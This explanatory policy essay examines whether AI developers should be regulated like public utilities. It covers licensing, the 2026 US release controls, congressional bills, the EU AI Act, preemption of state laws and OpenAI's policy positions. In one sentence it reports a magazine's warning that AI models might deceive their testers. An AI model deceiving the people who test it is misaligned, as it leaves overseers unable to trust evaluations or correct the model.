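| What needs permission | A company or a new facility | Each advanced model |
| Rules | Public statute | Unpublished framework |
| Procedure | Application to a commission, with appeal to a court | Letters and private negotiation |
| What the company must do in return | Serve the public at approved prices | Report risks and coordinate releases |

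A utility licence often protects its holder from competition, which helps the holder pay for serving everyone. A safety licence offers no such protection, because the government has no reason to turn away one developer with a safe model just because another has one too. The cost of testing may still discourage small developers, so requiring a safety licence can unintentionally limit competition.

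The June controls also worked against two ordinary utility duties, continuity of service and equal treatment. A government order cut off Anthropic's customers from two models overnight, and the government then restored access to a few trusted partners first. Both decisions may have had good security reasons. But the Center for American Progress points out that, under secret rules, an administration could give one political party's national committee early access to a new model and deny it to the other.

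Congress has considered clearer rules. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report from September on a draft bill by the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Developers of the most advanced models would have to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block an unsafe model, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The senators had not published a text and were still arguing over who would test the models.

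Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed much stricter controls on 23 September. Their bill would ban artificial superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that developers would then need the department's approval before deploying an advanced system, and that the bill faced long odds. Sanders and Casar write in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* that the ban covers any system that can match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". A court might find that some models already on sale in 2026 fit that description.

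Under the EU's AI Act, a company that trains a very large model must notify the European Commission within two weeks, but does not have to wait for approval. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test the model, order the company to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers resemble product-safety law more than a requirement to get a licence before entering the market.

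### Which utility duties do the measures contain?

| Measure | Prices | Duty to serve or equal treatment | Control of entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's 50% stake | Only through shareholder votes | No | No |
| OpenAI's offer of 5% | No | No | No |
| Nationalised data centres | Yes | Nationwide supply, but no defined duty | Not specified |
| Publicly built AI | Only its own | Depends on the government | No |
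| June 2026 release controls | No | No | Yes, for each model |
| Senate draft | No | No | Yes, for unsafe models |
| Sanders-Casar bill | No | No | Yes, for advanced systems |
| EU AI Act | No | No | Partly, since the Commission can order a withdrawal |

Sanders and Casar come closest to creating a permanent regulator for the whole industry. Their department would decide whether AI systems were safe, but it would not judge whether prices were fair.

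### Calls for utility regulation, but no bill

Some writers want AI companies to become regulated utilities. *Treat AI Like a Public Utility*, published in the socialist magazine Jacobin in July 2025, calls for this and for a public jobs programme for workers who lose their jobs to AI. It compares AI models to electric infrastructure, but opens by warning that the models might help novices create biological threats or deceive their testers. Utility rules would do little about either danger, and a duty to serve without safety exceptions could make the first one worse. Sitaraman wrote in October 2026 that the idea of treating AI as a public utility had become increasingly common.

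A search of news coverage found no bill in Congress that would set AI prices or impose a duty to serve on AI companies. The search did not cover state legislatures, so a state bill may exist.

Congress paid more attention to the price of the electricity that AI uses. In September, *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026) reported that the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing before the November elections was a "relatively toothless" one on consumers' electricity costs. Earlier that month, a Democratic senator blocked a bipartisan effort to make data centres pay for their demands on the power grid (Weaver, 2026, *Senate Democrat blocks data center electricity costs bill*).

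These proposals apply utility law to the electricity AI companies buy, not to the AI services they sell. Suppose an electricity company spends $200 million on new lines for one data centre. If it spreads the cost over a million other customers, each eventually pays $200. A utility commission can instead set a special rate for very large users, so that the data centre pays the whole sum.

The subject may come up again in 2027. The Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) reported in November that Senate Democrats were debating how to pass AI rules quickly in the next Congress.

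### Overriding state laws

States do most utility regulation in the US, so a federal law overriding state AI laws could block them from regulating AI as a utility. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove from a budget bill a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The Senate draft of September 2026 would override state AI laws.

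How much a federal law overriding state AI rules would affect utility regulation depends on its wording. A law that overrode only state rules on catastrophic risk would leave states free to cap AI prices. If it overrode every state law that regulates AI models, states couldn't regulate prices even if Congress had no price rules of its own. New York's $15 broadband plan survived in court partly because federal law neither regulated broadband prices nor stopped states from doing so.

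### What OpenAI asks for

OpenAI wants the narrower version. In its public policy agenda of 3 June, OpenAI (2026) supports overriding state laws on frontier safety risks once Congress has passed a comprehensive federal law on them. It wants that law to require the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate the most capable models. This is different from requiring approval for models. In the weeks before, Altman had urged Congress to fund testing instead, according to The Next Web's *US officials have discussed taking government stakes in AI companies*.

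The agenda also supports affordable access to AI, which OpenAI had earlier called a "Right to AI", and raises the possibility of public wealth funds. It doesn't mention controlling the price of AI or propose a utility commission to regulate AI. It does ask state utility commissions to set special rates that make data centres pay the extra costs they create, so OpenAI accepts these commissions' authority over the electricity it buys.

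Chris Lehane's idea of a public-private hybrid is vaguer. In the May interview with Axios, he argued that AI companies and the government depend on each other so much that managing the relationship might take a new kind of institution. He also feared that "bad politics" could crush the companies if they did not share their wealth, and pointed to Alaska, which shares its oil and gas revenue with residents. He did not say what duties the hybrid would have. OpenAI could still set its own prices if the hybrid shared profits, but not if it guaranteed service.

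OpenAI executives have also talked about government support. In late 2025 Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, said she expected a federal "backstop" to guarantee the financing of the company's data centres, and Altman suggested that the government would end up as AI's "insurer of last resort". Both soon backed away from these remarks, and Altman wrote that OpenAI did not want government guarantees for its data centres. Gizmodo thought Altman's speech in March comparing AI to a utility was a less direct way of raising the idea again. That is a guess about his motives, and he did not ask for a guarantee in the speech.

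A guarantee would be valuable, however. Suppose a company borrows $100 billion for data centres at 8% interest. If the government promised to repay the lenders if the company could not, they might accept 5%, which would save the company $3 billion a year. Taxpayers would take on the risk. Samuel Insull also wanted cheaper capital for his electricity company, but he offered to accept price controls in return.

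### Would a company welcome utility status?

Utility status would probably be a bad deal for an AI company that expects to grow quickly. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March because they hoped for very large profits. If a commission limited its profits to $10 billion a year, and investors would pay 20 times that for the whole company, it would be worth $200 billion and its owners would lose $652 billion. Giving the government 5% of the shares would cost them $42.6 billion, which may help explain why OpenAI has offered shares and not price controls.

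An AI developer would also get less protection from competition in return for regulation than electricity companies did. A state could stop a rival electricity company from running a second set of wires into a town. Congress could refuse to license a rival American developer, but stopping people from running open-weight models on their own computers would be much harder.

The bargain would look better to a company in trouble. If OpenAI could no longer raise money to cover its losses, its owners might value cost-based prices, protection from rivals and a guarantee for its debts more than freedom from regulation. Customers would then pay more to keep a weak company in business. Legislators would have to judge whether its service was important enough to justify that, and whether another supplier could serve its customers instead.
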